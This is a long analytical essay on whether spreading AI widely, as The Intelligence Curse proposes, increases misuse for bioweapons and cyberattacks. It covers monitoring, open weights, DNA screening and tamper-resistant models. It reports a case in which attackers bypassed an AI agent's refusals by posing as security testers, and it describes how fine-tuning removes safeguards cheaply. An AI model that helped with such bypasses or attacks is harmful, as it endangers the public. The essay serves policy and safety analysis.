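# Does spreading AI widely make misuse more likely? The objection to the "diffuse" remedy in The Intelligence Curse

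## What Drago and Laine propose, and the risk they acknowledge

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025) is a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine about what happens to ordinary people if artificial intelligence takes over most paid work. They follow OpenAI in defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. They expect AGI to leave governments and companies with little reason to care about people, and they propose a three-part remedy: avert AI catastrophes, diffuse AI widely, and democratize institutions. But diffusing powerful AI widely also gives it to people who want to do harm, which may cause the catastrophes that the first part of the remedy is meant to prevent.

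### The curse

Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies look after people for two reasons. People bring in money through taxes or profits, and they can threaten the position of the powerful by voting or protesting. A government that lives off taxes on its citizens' work gains from good schools and reliable courts, and a technology company short of engineers will pay them lavishly and offer perks such as laundry service. AI that does the same work for less money takes away the first reason and may in time weaken the second. Once powerful actors have ready access to general intelligence, they lose their incentive to invest in people, which Drago and Laine call the intelligence curse.

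The Intelligence Curse takes its name from the resource curse, in which a country rich in oil or minerals does worse by its citizens than countries with more varied economies, because the state can live on resource revenue and does not need to develop a population it can tax. The Democratic Republic of Congo has more than $24 trillion in untapped minerals, yet about 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine expect AI revenue to have the same effect more strongly, since AI does not run out and could also replace the officials and soldiers whom an oil state still needs. Resource-rich countries have had two lasting ways out. Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it struck oil, and it spread the benefits. Other countries can diversify by building industries that depend on human labour, so that the state gains from educated citizens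 again. Oman's rulers shared oil wealth because they feared revolt, but Drago and Laine do not count on such fear where AI can spot nearly every threat to a regime.

### A remedy worked out from the end

"Democratize" follows Norway's way out of the resource curse, and "diffuse" follows the strategy of diversification. Drago and Laine arrived at the full list by working backward from the society they want to the conditions it depends on.

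Drago and Laine begin with institutions strong enough, and close enough to citizens, to share out the gains from AI, but they doubt that such institutions would last by themselves. Political power has tended to follow economic power, and voters whose work nobody needs would depend on the goodwill of whoever owns the machines. In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Confronting the Intelligence Curse*, Drago said that the English barons won Magna Carta because their possessions gave them something to bargain with. *The Intelligence Curse* gives an earlier example. Bronze was scarce, so only a small chariot-riding elite could carry bronze weapons, and that elite ruled. Iron could equip whole armies, and as it spread, power decentralized and economic inequality fell. Drago and Laine rightly present this as a story about technology and equality, but iron had this effect by arming many people.

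Drago and Laine think that stable democracy needs citizens with economic weight, and that in an economy that runs on AI, this weight has to come from ordinary people using and owning AI themselves. They therefore want to diffuse AI, or spread it widely. But they write in *The Intelligence Curse* that spreading powerful technology "creates risks of bad actors (whether human or AI) causing havoc". On the Limitless Podcast they gave the familiar examples that people might use AI to make bioweapons or mount cyberattacks, or that a misaligned AI might take over. They think these catastrophes have to be averted before diffusion can be safe because, as they said there, "it's going to be really hard to diffuse unless you avert".

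Drago and Laine accept that spreading AI can lead to misuse, which is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, and to proliferation, which is the spread of a dangerous capability to more and more actors. The objection starts from the same premise, so a critic can focus on whether their way of dealing with the danger would work.

An attack that misused AI would cause direct harm, and fear of another would give governments a reason to take AI out of private hands, which the plan is meant to prevent. Drago and Laine call such an attack a "warning shot", meaning an AI-related disaster that is not existential but could change policy.

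In a footnote, Drago and Laine argue that diffusion helps against a rogue AI, because taking over is harder in a world where many others also have capable AI, unless AI improves itself extremely fast. They do not make the same claim about human misuse, for which their plan relies on the defences.

### What "diffuse" covers

Diffusion includes much more than giving away models, beginning with tools that make workers better at their jobs without replacing them. In April 2025, Drago and Laine gave the example of Cursor, a program for writing software with AI that keeps a human engineer in charge. They wanted more products like it, with better interfaces, augmented reality and eventually non-invasive brain-computer links, so that people could direct AI faster and more carefully.

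Drago and Laine also want to make it easy for people to fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on chosen material. A small firm could then put its local knowledge and taste into an AI system. People would need to control their data to benefit much from this, so Drago and Laine propose tools for collecting it, trading it on fair terms and keeping it away from the large AI companies. They hope that the data for training factory robots will also be spread among many owners.

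Distributed training, which the company Prime Intellect is attempting, might let decentralized groups train AI models. Local computing would let people run models on hardware they control, and Drago and Laine hope every home will one day have a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs AI. Price also affects who can use AI. They imagine a system that can mostly do some skilled job for about $20,000 a year. A company could replace an employee at that price, but few individuals could afford to use the system for themselves.

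Drago and Laine's main check on such prices is open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download, run and modify. A recent example is Inkling, which Mira Murati's company Thinking Machines released in July 2026 for businesses that want to customize AI and not merely rent it, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Drago told The Cognitive Revolution that without open models the owners of AI could charge everyone else ever higher rents, and that turning intelligence into a cheap commodity is necessary for breaking the curse. On the Limitless Podcast, Drago and Laine broadly favoured open source, especially in a world that had first protected itself against the biggest disasters.

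The items on this list do not all carry the same risk. A company that runs a coding assistant on its own servers can watch for abuse and cut users off, but nobody has that control over a model with open weights. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes open release as irreversible and warns that users can remove a model's safety training, though it discusses open release in general and not Drago and Laine's remedy. The misuse objection is therefore much weaker against a better interface for engineers than against open-weight AI, which is the item Drago can least easily give up.

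### Tools first, agents later

Drago and Laine divide diffusion into two stages. In the first, AI remains patchy enough that a person working with it does better than the AI alone. They want to prolong this stage by building tools rather than fully autonomous agents. Each added year would give more people time to gain skills and ownership in the AI economy, and would allow time for a political response. Writing in April 2025, they thought they had at least a few years. They cited a trend line from the evaluation group METR that put AI almost seven years away from completing month-long software tasks with 80% accuracy, but added that breakthroughs would very likely shorten that time.

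That is an early-2025 extrapolation, and the first stage could turn out shorter. Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, a 2026 statement that cites the series with approval, already names mathematics as a field where AI solves long-standing problems on its own. A shorter first stage would create problems for the remedy, because ownership would have to spread faster and the defences would have less time to mature.

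In the second stage, AI does most of the work, and people delegate, own and set goals. Drago and Laine's main proposal for this stage is user-aligned AI, which would serve the goals and judgment of one user. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people give them, and Drago and Laine complain that most of it aims at a company's policy or some general notion of human values. User-aligned agents would work throughout the economy, each tied to a particular person, who would receive the agent's earnings and pay income tax on them.

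This arrangement needs an explanation of why the person would still be economically useful. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, take theirs from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among individuals in incomplete and often contradictory pieces, so even a clever central planner will allocate resources worse than people who act on what they know. A resident who keeps hearing the neighbours wish for a coffee shop knows something that even a superintelligent corporation could miss. Much of this knowledge is tacit and depends on context and on being physically present, so little of it reaches the internet text that language models learn from, and the models tend towards a bland average of what is online. To gather all of this knowledge, an AI planner would need "a camera on every corner, a microphone on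 every person".

On this view, people keep something of value as long as they put it into AI they control. They start with tools, train them on what they know, and gradually hand over more of the work while still owning the proceeds.

This is a reasonable argument for having many differently trained AI systems, at least while local knowledge stays hard to collect. It doesn't show that their owners will mean well, and Thinking Machines, which makes a similar argument, concedes that the power to shape a model deeply includes the power to shape it for harmful purposes. The argument also doesn't lead directly to open weights. A company can let customers fine-tune a model that stays on its own servers, and Thinking Machines judges that this captures most of the benefits of openness while letting the company monitor use and revoke access.

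Drago would object to this, partly because of the rents and partly because of the data. He warned on The Cognitive Revolution that a company that holds a worker's knowledge could sell it or use it to automate the worker's job. Workshop Labs, which he co-founded, planned to use encryption and secure hardware so that even the company could not exploit what its customers taught their models. The same privacy might keep a provider from noticing that a customer was planning an attack.

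### Lock down or build

Drago and Laine see two ways to avert catastrophe. Governments could lock down the AI companies, centralize the technology and stop it from proliferating, or people could build technical solutions to the dangers and let the technology spread. Drago and Laine choose the second because they think a lock-down is the most likely way to trigger the intelligence curse. They still ask governments to pay for crash programmes in defensive technology, and they accept that some restrictions on AI, such as limiting what totalitarian states can get, help to keep power dispersed.

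Most of what Drago and Laine propose to build is hardening, which means making the world harder to attack, for example by screening DNA orders or repairing insecure software. They expect each defence to have holes, so they rely on several layers together to make disaster extremely unlikely. Drago has since added work on making models tamper-resistant, so that their safeguards better survive attempts to retrain them. How well these measures can work depends partly on the offence-defence balance, or whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more. Thinking Machines calls the net effect of open models on that balance uncertain, even though it has a commercial reason to be optimistic about them.

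The plan also has a timing problem. On the Limitless Podcast, Drago and Laine said that they wanted defences in place before AI could design bioweapons or carry out cyberattacks. They also wanted as many people as possible to benefit from AI as quickly as possible, so that ownership would be widespread before the most radical systems arrived. Both goals depend on acting before AI advances too far, and nothing in the plan ensures that the defences will be ready before the technology has spread. Gus Docker, who interviewed Drago for the Future of Life Institute, asked what happens if defenders deal with one danger and then another appears. Without central control as a backup, he asked, is everyone at the mercy of how the technology turns out? Drago granted much of the point. "We are at the mercy of how fast we can rush our defenses," he said, and he concluded that rushing them is among the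 most important work there is.

*The Intelligence Curse* is less clear about how good the defences must be. It refers to lowering risks to "an acceptable level" but gives no figure. A level of protection that is acceptable against ordinary computer crime might be far too low against an engineered pandemic, where one successful attack could be catastrophic. Whether the objection defeats the remedy therefore depends on whether the defences can be ready soon enough, and be complete enough, to make it safe to spread AI widely.

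## How wider access could increase misuse

Few critics have aimed the misuse objection at Drago and Laine by name. Gus Docker put it to Drago in their interview for the Future of Life Institute, which The Cognitive Revolution republished, and a reader raised a related point when the series came out. Most of the argument comes from people writing about the spread of AI in general. Put together, it has five steps:

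1. If more people have powerful AI, more of the people who have it will want to do harm.
2. An AI that is loyal to its user may help that user hurt somebody else.
3. When people run a model privately, nobody else can see them planning an attack.
4. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it cannot take them back.
5. Some attacks cost less than the defences against them, so giving attackers and defenders the same AI can leave the defenders worse off.

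### More users, and AI that takes their side

Suppose one person in a million would use AI to attempt a serious attack. A system with ten thousand users would probably have no such person, while a system with a hundred million would have about a hundred. Most would fail, and some could have done the same damage without AI. The risk added by wider access depends on how many attacks would succeed only because the attacker had AI.

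*AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay about the spread of AI in general, argues that AI will help most with weapons whose main obstacle is expertise. An AI can explain how to build a nuclear weapon, but the builder still needs a huge industrial plant to enrich uranium. Biological weapons need much less equipment. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money but failed to make them because its members misunderstood the organisms they were working with, a mistake that a capable AI might have corrected.

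Developers can't easily spread AI's useful skills while holding back the dangerous ones, because the two overlap. A model that helps medical researchers understand diseases also contains information useful to a bioweapon maker, and a model that finds security holes for a company can find them for a thief. The reader who commented on the series argued that AI able to automate the entire economy must already be dangerous, because it could do every job at firms that can already create military, chemical or biological threats. Laine answered "Exactly!" and pointed out that the series has a section on reducing such dangers. The reader was mainly worried about AI escaping human control, but Laine's answer also applies to misuse. In the second stage of diffusion, Drago and Laine want ordinary people to own AI that can do most work, which by Laine's own account is dangerous unless the defences hold.

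User-aligned AI could also make misuse easier. In his interview with Docker, Drago said that he wanted models to be "aligned to you and loyal to you alone". His examples were about companies that betray their customers, such as by offering an assistant that recommends a hotel because the hotel has paid for it. Loyalty to the user is a good answer to that problem, but protecting a stranger whom the user wants to hurt requires the AI to refuse the user's request.

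A developer could train a user-aligned AI to act like a good lawyer, who takes the client's side but will not help the client commit a crime. Such limits now come from company policies and general human values, and Drago and Laine complain that alignment research concentrates on these. They still have to explain who would decide what a user-aligned AI refuses to do.

### Which checks survive

How much the objection matters depends on how people get their AI. A model can refuse a request, and a provider can watch for abuse and cut a user off. The forms of diffusion that Drago and Laine support differ in which of these checks they keep.

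| How people get the AI | Refusals | Monitoring | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool on a company's servers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private model on a company's servers | Yes, unless customers can train them away | Limited or none | Yes, but the company may not know when to use it |
| Open-weight model on another company's servers | Up to that company | Up to that company | From that company only |
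| Open-weight model on the user's own hardware | The user can remove them | None | None |

An ordinary hosted tool keeps all three. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes work at several stages, from training the model and testing it for harmful outputs to enforcing the rules during use. In *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI promises to act, and to revoke access if necessary, when it detects someone trying to use its tools to plan violence.

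These checks often fail at first. Hiebert points out in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What’s the Real Risk?* that people have found ways around the safeguards of every major chatbot. But a provider that discovers abuse can still act. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organizations and broken into a few of them. The attackers got past the model's refusals by posing as security testers, and the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic noticed the activity in September, investigated for about ten days, closed the accounts and warned the affected organizations. This came too late for some of the victims, but it ended the group's access. If the attackers had run an equally capable model on their own machines, Anthropic would have had no accounts to close.

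### Private hosting and Workshop Labs

Workshop Labs, Drago's company, set out to offer something between a hosted tool and an open model. In his interview with Docker, Drago said a customer's data would travel encrypted to a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the operator cannot read. The customer could check which code was running there and confirm that nothing was leaking.

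In the same interview, Drago endorsed "AI privilege", Sam Altman's proposal that what people tell an AI should be legally protected, much as conversations with a lawyer are. Drago's reason was that an assistant that knows someone's whole life would be a powerful weapon against them. But such a privilege might also keep evidence from investigators after a crime.

Privacy and monitoring can be partly combined. Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ* describes one way to do this. Tinfoil, which Workshop Labs worked with on secure hardware, runs AI models inside enclaves. In its chat product, software inside the enclave checks the model's answers against part of the company's usage policy. If the software finds a violation, Tinfoil learns only which conversation and account broke the rules, not what the conversation said or what kind of violation it was. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, an OpenAI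 talk, Tetali also argues that encryption and secure hardware can support strong safeguards against misuse.

But Tinfoil applies this check only to its chat product. It does not inspect requests made through its programming interface or the programs that customers run in its enclaves. For those, it still sees billing records and traffic volume, and it can close an account, but it has little way of telling a pharmaceutical researcher from someone trying to make a poison. Private hosting can therefore keep some monitoring if the provider builds it in, but the privacy technology does not require the provider to do so.

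Workshop Labs has said more about protecting customers' data than about catching a customer who means harm. The clearest public sign of how it thinks about misuse is its plan to run a safety evaluation on some of its training code before giving the code away. In March 2026 a team member posting as addiefoote8 announced the code, which fine-tunes Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On one server with eight processors, the team had raised the training speed from 125 to 6,660 tokens (small pieces of text) a second. Drago explained in the same discussion that they were checking whether training code about fifty times faster would seriously "democratize dangerous bio capabilities", and that he expected it would not.

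It was responsible to check before releasing the code, because cheaper customization is itself a form of diffusion. But Drago did not say what result would have stopped the release, and after release the company could not control what people trained with the code. Drago and Laine have since joined Thinking Machines, whose *Service Terms of Use* let customers download models they have fine-tuned and run them in their own environment for "lawful purposes". Once a customer has done that, lawful use remains a legal condition, but the company can no longer enforce it by switching off a server.

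### What changes when the weights are public

Open-weight models are usually trained to refuse harmful requests, but this gives little protection if a user can train the refusals away. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* measures the difference by multiplying a model's score on a test of hazardous biological knowledge by the share of harmful biological requests it complies with. A model that knows a lot but refuses nearly all of these requests scores close to zero. If someone removes the refusals, the result rises towards the model's score on the knowledge test. The safety of a model with more hazardous knowledge therefore depends more on refusals that a user can remove.

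Many safeguards are separate from a model's weights. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tested Moonshot's later model Kimi K3 and found that the company's filter was active on Moonshot's own service but absent when another company hosted the official weights. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* welcomes the release of such models but notes that whoever holds the weights sets the usage policy, and that Kimi K3 will accept many requests that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refuses. Many of those requests are surely harmless, and people have good reasons to be annoyed by needless refusals, but people with harmful requests get the same freedom.

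The size of the best open models still gives a little protection. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, expected in January 2026 that a pair of $10,000 desktop computers could run a trillion-parameter Kimi model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, it takes up about 1.4 terabytes, more than those two computers can hold in memory. So not everyone can run the best open models at home yet. But a small company or a well-funded criminal group could afford the hardware, and others can rent it.

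Docker pressed Drago on the fact that nobody can take an open model back. A company that finds a problem with a hosted model can replace it with a more limited version, but once the weights are open, the first version stays in circulation. Weights shared with a limited group can also spread. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted it online for anyone to download. Drago accepted the point and put his hopes in tamper-resistant models, which would stop working if someone tried to restore dangerous knowledge that had been removed.

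The harm from any single release also depends on what people can already download. Fortune (2026) reported that when Thinking Machines released Inkling, the company said it was "not the strongest model available today, closed or open." Someone looking for the most capable open model to misuse would have had better options, so Inkling probably added little to the danger. An open model more capable than those already available could add more.

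### Why high prices will not keep AI scarce

Drago and Laine dislike high prices for AI because such prices shut out ordinary people. High prices also shut out attackers without much money, so they may delay the worst misuse, but not for long.

The most advanced models are getting more expensive to train, while the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability is falling. Better algorithms need less computation for the same result, and better chips do more computation for the same money. If a dollar buys three times as much effective computation each year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost about $4 million in five years. At first, only a few companies can afford to train a model with a given dangerous ability, but later a startup will be able to, and eventually a criminal group will too.

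Richer developers also gain from more efficient algorithms. If a new algorithm lets a company do with 100 processors what used to take 1,000, it can use the other 900 to train a more capable model. The leading companies will therefore usually reach a dangerous ability first and have it to themselves for a time. Export controls and secrecy can lengthen that period, but other researchers will tend to find the same improvements. As more organizations become able to train such models, thieves will have more places to steal them from, including some with poor security.

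Governments have lost control of a technology in this way before. Until the 1970s, serious cryptography needed expensive machines, and the American and British governments dominated it. Then academic researchers published strong encryption methods, personal computers became fast enough to run them, and the internet carried them across borders. By about 2000, government attempts to restrict them had largely failed. Most people are better off as a result, because encryption mainly protects those who use it. If cheap computers had made it easier to break codes than to make them, the same loss of control would have exposed banks and private messages.

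*AI and Cheap Weapons* leaves open whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity overall, but predicts that attackers will have the advantage against old, critical systems that are rarely patched. The 2017 NotPetya attack gives this some support. It used a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had discovered and then lost to hackers. Microsoft had released a free patch months earlier, but it had not reached enough computers, and the attack caused around $10 billion in damage.

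The falling cost of AI also complicates the objection. If dangerous abilities will become cheap even without Drago and Laine's remedy, the remedy cannot be the sole cause of their spread, but it can make them spread sooner. The objection must then be that diffusion deprives defenders of time they need, and it is possible to estimate roughly how much time they have.

### The gap between open and closed models

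In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi estimated that the model was at least four months behind the best closed models, with a median guess of six months. He thought it probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use, so comparing scores alone could make the gap look shorter than it is. At launch, Moonshot AI acknowledged that Kimi K3's overall performance trailed two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol.

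In a 2025 conversation with Docker, Drago described the gap of about six months between closed and open models as good news, because it meant that open models could compete and keep prices down. For someone defending a hospital's computers, that gap is roughly how long they have after a new hacking ability first appears in a closed model before it reaches a model that nobody can monitor. A shorter gap helps Drago and Laine's aim of breaking up a monopoly but gives defenders less time. Zvi adds that AI now improves more each month than it used to, so a model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable.

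Drago told Docker that powerful open models are coming, so people who take AI safety seriously will have to work on making them safe.

### How much AI helps someone make a biological weapon

Cybercrime already provides examples of misuse. The case for biological misuse rests mostly on tests and experiments, and they disagree.

By early 2025, AI could outscore most experts on a written virology test. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) contains 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists, answering questions in their own specialties with internet access, got about 22% right. OpenAI's o3 model got about 44% and beat 94% of the experts.

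A laboratory experiment gave a more reassuring result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the research organization Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of tasks related to virus research with either AI and the internet or the internet alone. About 5% of those with AI completed the core sequence, compared with nearly 7% of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. So few people finished that the trial cannot rule out a moderate benefit from AI, and it used models from mid-2025, which are now far behind.

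The experiment fits what sceptics have long said, that reading the right instructions is very different from being able to carry them out. One sceptic, Mauroni, doubts the many predictions that loners will soon make pandemics in their garages in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. An older essay, *Propaganda or Science*, argues that if 99.9% of the difficulty of making a bioweapon lies in something other than knowledge, such as getting materials or growing them in quantity, an AI that supplies knowledge can remove only the remaining 0.1%. Open models would then add very little to the danger.

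That sum adds the difficulties together, but an attacker has to overcome all of them, so the chances of overcoming each one should be multiplied. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting the science right and a 1% chance of managing everything else, the chance of success is one in a thousand. If AI raises the first figure to 50%, the chance of success rises to five in a thousand, even though everything else is as hard as before. The sceptics could still be right that the danger is small, but a fivefold increase in the chance of success, with many more people who might try, is not obviously negligible when a single success could start a pandemic.

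The sceptics' case gives Drago and Laine some support, because it resembles their own view of work. They think people will stay valuable because much of what they know is tacit and hard to write down. Laboratory skill is a good example. But their remedy is for people to record that kind of knowledge and train AI on it. If the tools become good at capturing what a skilled technician knows, they could weaken one of the main obstacles to misuse.

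## Defences first: can the world and the models be made safe enough?

Drago and Laine's first reply to the misuse objection is that defences should be built before dangerous technologies. On the Limitless Podcast, they said that people can choose, to some extent, which technologies to develop first. They think this can work even if rival countries refuse to cooperate, because a country can build defences without falling behind in AI.

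The Intelligence Curse supports open source "especially" in a protected world, but does not make the defences a strict condition for openness. That leaves room for open models before the world is protected, so it matters how good the defences are now and how quickly they are improving.

### The proposed layers

For biology, *The Intelligence Curse* first proposes checks on purchases. Suppliers of dangerous biological materials would check who their customers are, as banks do to catch money laundering, and companies that make DNA to order would screen each order. In 2025, DNA screening was voluntary and looked mostly for known pathogens. Drago and Laine also want AI to estimate whether an unfamiliar sequence could start a pandemic.

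If somebody released a pathogen anyway, wastewater monitoring could reveal its spread, and ultraviolet lamps in ventilation systems could kill it in the air. Hospitals and ports could use a haze of triethylene glycol, a chemical that Drago and Laine describe as safe to breathe but deadly to pathogens. They also want vaccines distributed faster, though clinical trials slow the approval of new ones.

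The Intelligence Curse describes old code run by organizations with little technical skill as the main concern in cybersecurity, especially when that code controls physical infrastructure. AI could rewrite such code from the ground up, or make it affordable to prove mathematically that a program does what it should, which is called formal verification. It could also scan incoming messages for attempts to trick employees and search logs for signs of a break-in.

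Private companies are unlikely to build all of this alone, especially the biological defences. Drago and Laine therefore ask governments for crash programmes modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to get Covid-19 vaccines into use quickly. They also want governments to make DNA suppliers check their customers, pay for wastewater monitoring and ban research that creates pathogens with pandemic potential.

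### What imperfect layers can achieve

A simple calculation shows how several imperfect defences can together give good protection, and what could undermine it. Suppose that 10 million people use an AI system, that one in a million of them attempts mass harm, and that 10% of attempts would succeed against an undefended world. Ten people would then make an attempt, and on average one would succeed. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − e^(−S), where S is the expected number of successes. Here S is 1, so the chance is about 63%.

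If three layers of defence each stop half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and the layers fail independently, one-eighth of those attacks get through all three. If the layers all fail against the same attacks, the second and third add nothing.

| Users | Defences | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | None | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | Three independent layers | 0.125 | 12% |
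| 10 million | Three layers that miss the same attacks | 0.5 | 39% |
| 100 million | Three independent layers | 1.25 | 71% |

The figures are only illustrative, but the last row is a problem for Drago and Laine because it shows that defences have to improve as AI spreads. With ten times as many users, the world is in more danger with three independent layers than it was with the original 10 million users and no defences. Getting back to 12% would take three or four more independent layers of the same quality.

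Some of the proposed layers of defence would probably fail together. Customer checks and order screening both happen when someone buys DNA, so an attacker who gets it another way avoids both. Wastewater monitoring and ultraviolet lamps would still work, because they detect or inactivate the pathogen after its release. They can keep an outbreak small but cannot prevent the attack.

### DNA screening in 2026

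DNA synthesis screening has made the clearest progress of these defences. On 5 November 2026 the United States published a national policy on it, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which draws on a report in *Science*. For the first time, researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

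The policy still has large gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that it covers only sequences of at least 50 base pairs, the units of DNA, so an attacker might split an order into shorter pieces. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it leaves out the many benchtop machines already in use and the other ways of altering DNA. She would also put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness. The effort falls far short of Operation Warp Speed, as the government has given much of the work to its standards institute without enough money to do it.

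The policy also leaves out American researchers without federal funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to close that gap and says the legislative text already exists. Foreign suppliers are harder to reach, but Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that many may adopt screening anyway if they need it to sell to American customers.

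Attackers could still find suppliers that don't screen, even if the biosecurity field meets its own targets. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) hope that by 2030 more than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines will screen both orders and customers. Almost a fifth could still fail to do so. Most attackers would face a check if they chose suppliers at random, but an attacker who knows which companies are careless will go straight to them. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies that make it hard for attackers to tell which suppliers might let an order through.

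### Software and the head start for defenders

The history of cybersecurity is somewhat encouraging for Drago and Laine. In a general essay on AI for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point to fuzzers, programs that find flaws in software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have outperformed human experts for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained the most from them, partly because they have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do.

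But attackers can usually adopt a new tool faster than defenders. A hospital that wants to use AI for defence may need a budget, trained staff and permission to change software that its patients depend on, while a criminal needs none of these. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk.

AI companies have given some defenders a head start. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organizations early access to a model good at finding software flaws, and OpenAI has a cybersecurity grant programme. Kapoor and Narayanan call both efforts important but insufficient, and want AI-assisted security testing to reach organizations that cannot defend themselves. They describe the American government's work on resilience as underwhelming.

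A developer can offer early access only while it controls who uses the model. If it publishes the weights on the first day, attackers and defenders get them at the same time. Drago and Laine could still favour releasing open models after defenders have had time with them, but that would mean accepting a period in which a few companies decide who gets the best AI.

### Models that never learned the dangerous material

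Drago responded to Docker's point that nobody can recall open models by proposing tamper resistance. On The Cognitive Revolution, he called a model that breaks under hostile retraining the "holy grail" and cited the researcher Kyle O'Brien's work as evidence of progress.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data so that models would never learn it. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. A filter flagged any document that contained at least two suspicious terms. The stricter version discarded every flagged document, about 8% of those in the main phase of training. Another version used a small AI classifier late in training to keep flagged documents that were harmless. This two-step filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

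The researchers then tested the models on questions about biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon maker would need to know. They left out questions that other models could answer from the multiple-choice options alone. When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance. Their performance in unrelated subjects did not measurably decline.

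O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text, in about 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards, which suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, usually fail within several hundred steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as those safeguards. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge. That suits Drago and Laine, who want people to be able to customize their models easily.

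Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. A second method, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, stopped models from using the passage, but no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. They reasonably add that an attacker who can already find the right passage gains less from having a model read it.

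They also concede that 10,000 steps is not many, because anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expected good training material to be a bigger obstacle. The dataset they used in the attack, together with its companion datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to make.

### Stronger filters and cheap attacks

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) improved on this method by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They tested it on medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model was as poor at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent was only about one-thirtieth.

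In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used some of the removed medical text, adjusting the model at regular intervals during training to make it worse at predicting that text. For a model with a billion parameters, an attacker then needed twenty times as much fine-tuning as with filtering alone to restore its grasp of medical writing, but this was still only about two million tokens, or roughly twenty novels.

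Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) worked out what such an attack costs in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They removed viral proteins from the training data of specialized biology models, then fine-tuned the models on the missing proteins. Restoring the lost ability took at most about $80 of computing, even for their largest model. They estimate that someone could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100 if they already had suitable text. Most data on viral proteins is public, so the difficulty of getting the data, which O'Brien and colleagues were counting on, hardly exists there.

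The cost did rise with model size, so filtering may protect much larger models better. Maiwald and colleagues also found that their models learned little about a missing family of viruses from the families that remained. Restricting access to the most dangerous data could therefore make filtering more useful, though it would make science less open.

*TamperBench* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with impressive results. Researchers who develop safeguards often report that they survive thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but the best last only several hundred when other researchers attack them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), whose two lead researchers also led *Deep Ignorance*, accept in their survey *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. The realistic aim is therefore to make the attack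 more trouble than it is worth.

The cost of retraining a model would still be a useful defence against people with little money or skill. It would do much less against a well-funded group, and one capable person could retrain a model and publish the new weights, letting everyone else avoid that cost.

Casper and colleagues also doubt that filtering will work equally well for every danger. Knowledge of pathogens is fairly easy to separate from the rest of what a model learns, but the skills for attacking and defending computers overlap heavily. Drago and Laine want AI to find and repair flaws in software, which a model that knew nothing about those flaws could not do. Their plan therefore has to rely mainly on hardening to deal with cyberattacks.

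A developer can also release a model in stages, offering limited access first and publishing the weights only after seeing how people use it. Casper and colleagues recommend more research on this. A staged release would give developers some of the feedback that Docker said open models lack, but only until they published the weights.

### The next danger, and the one after that

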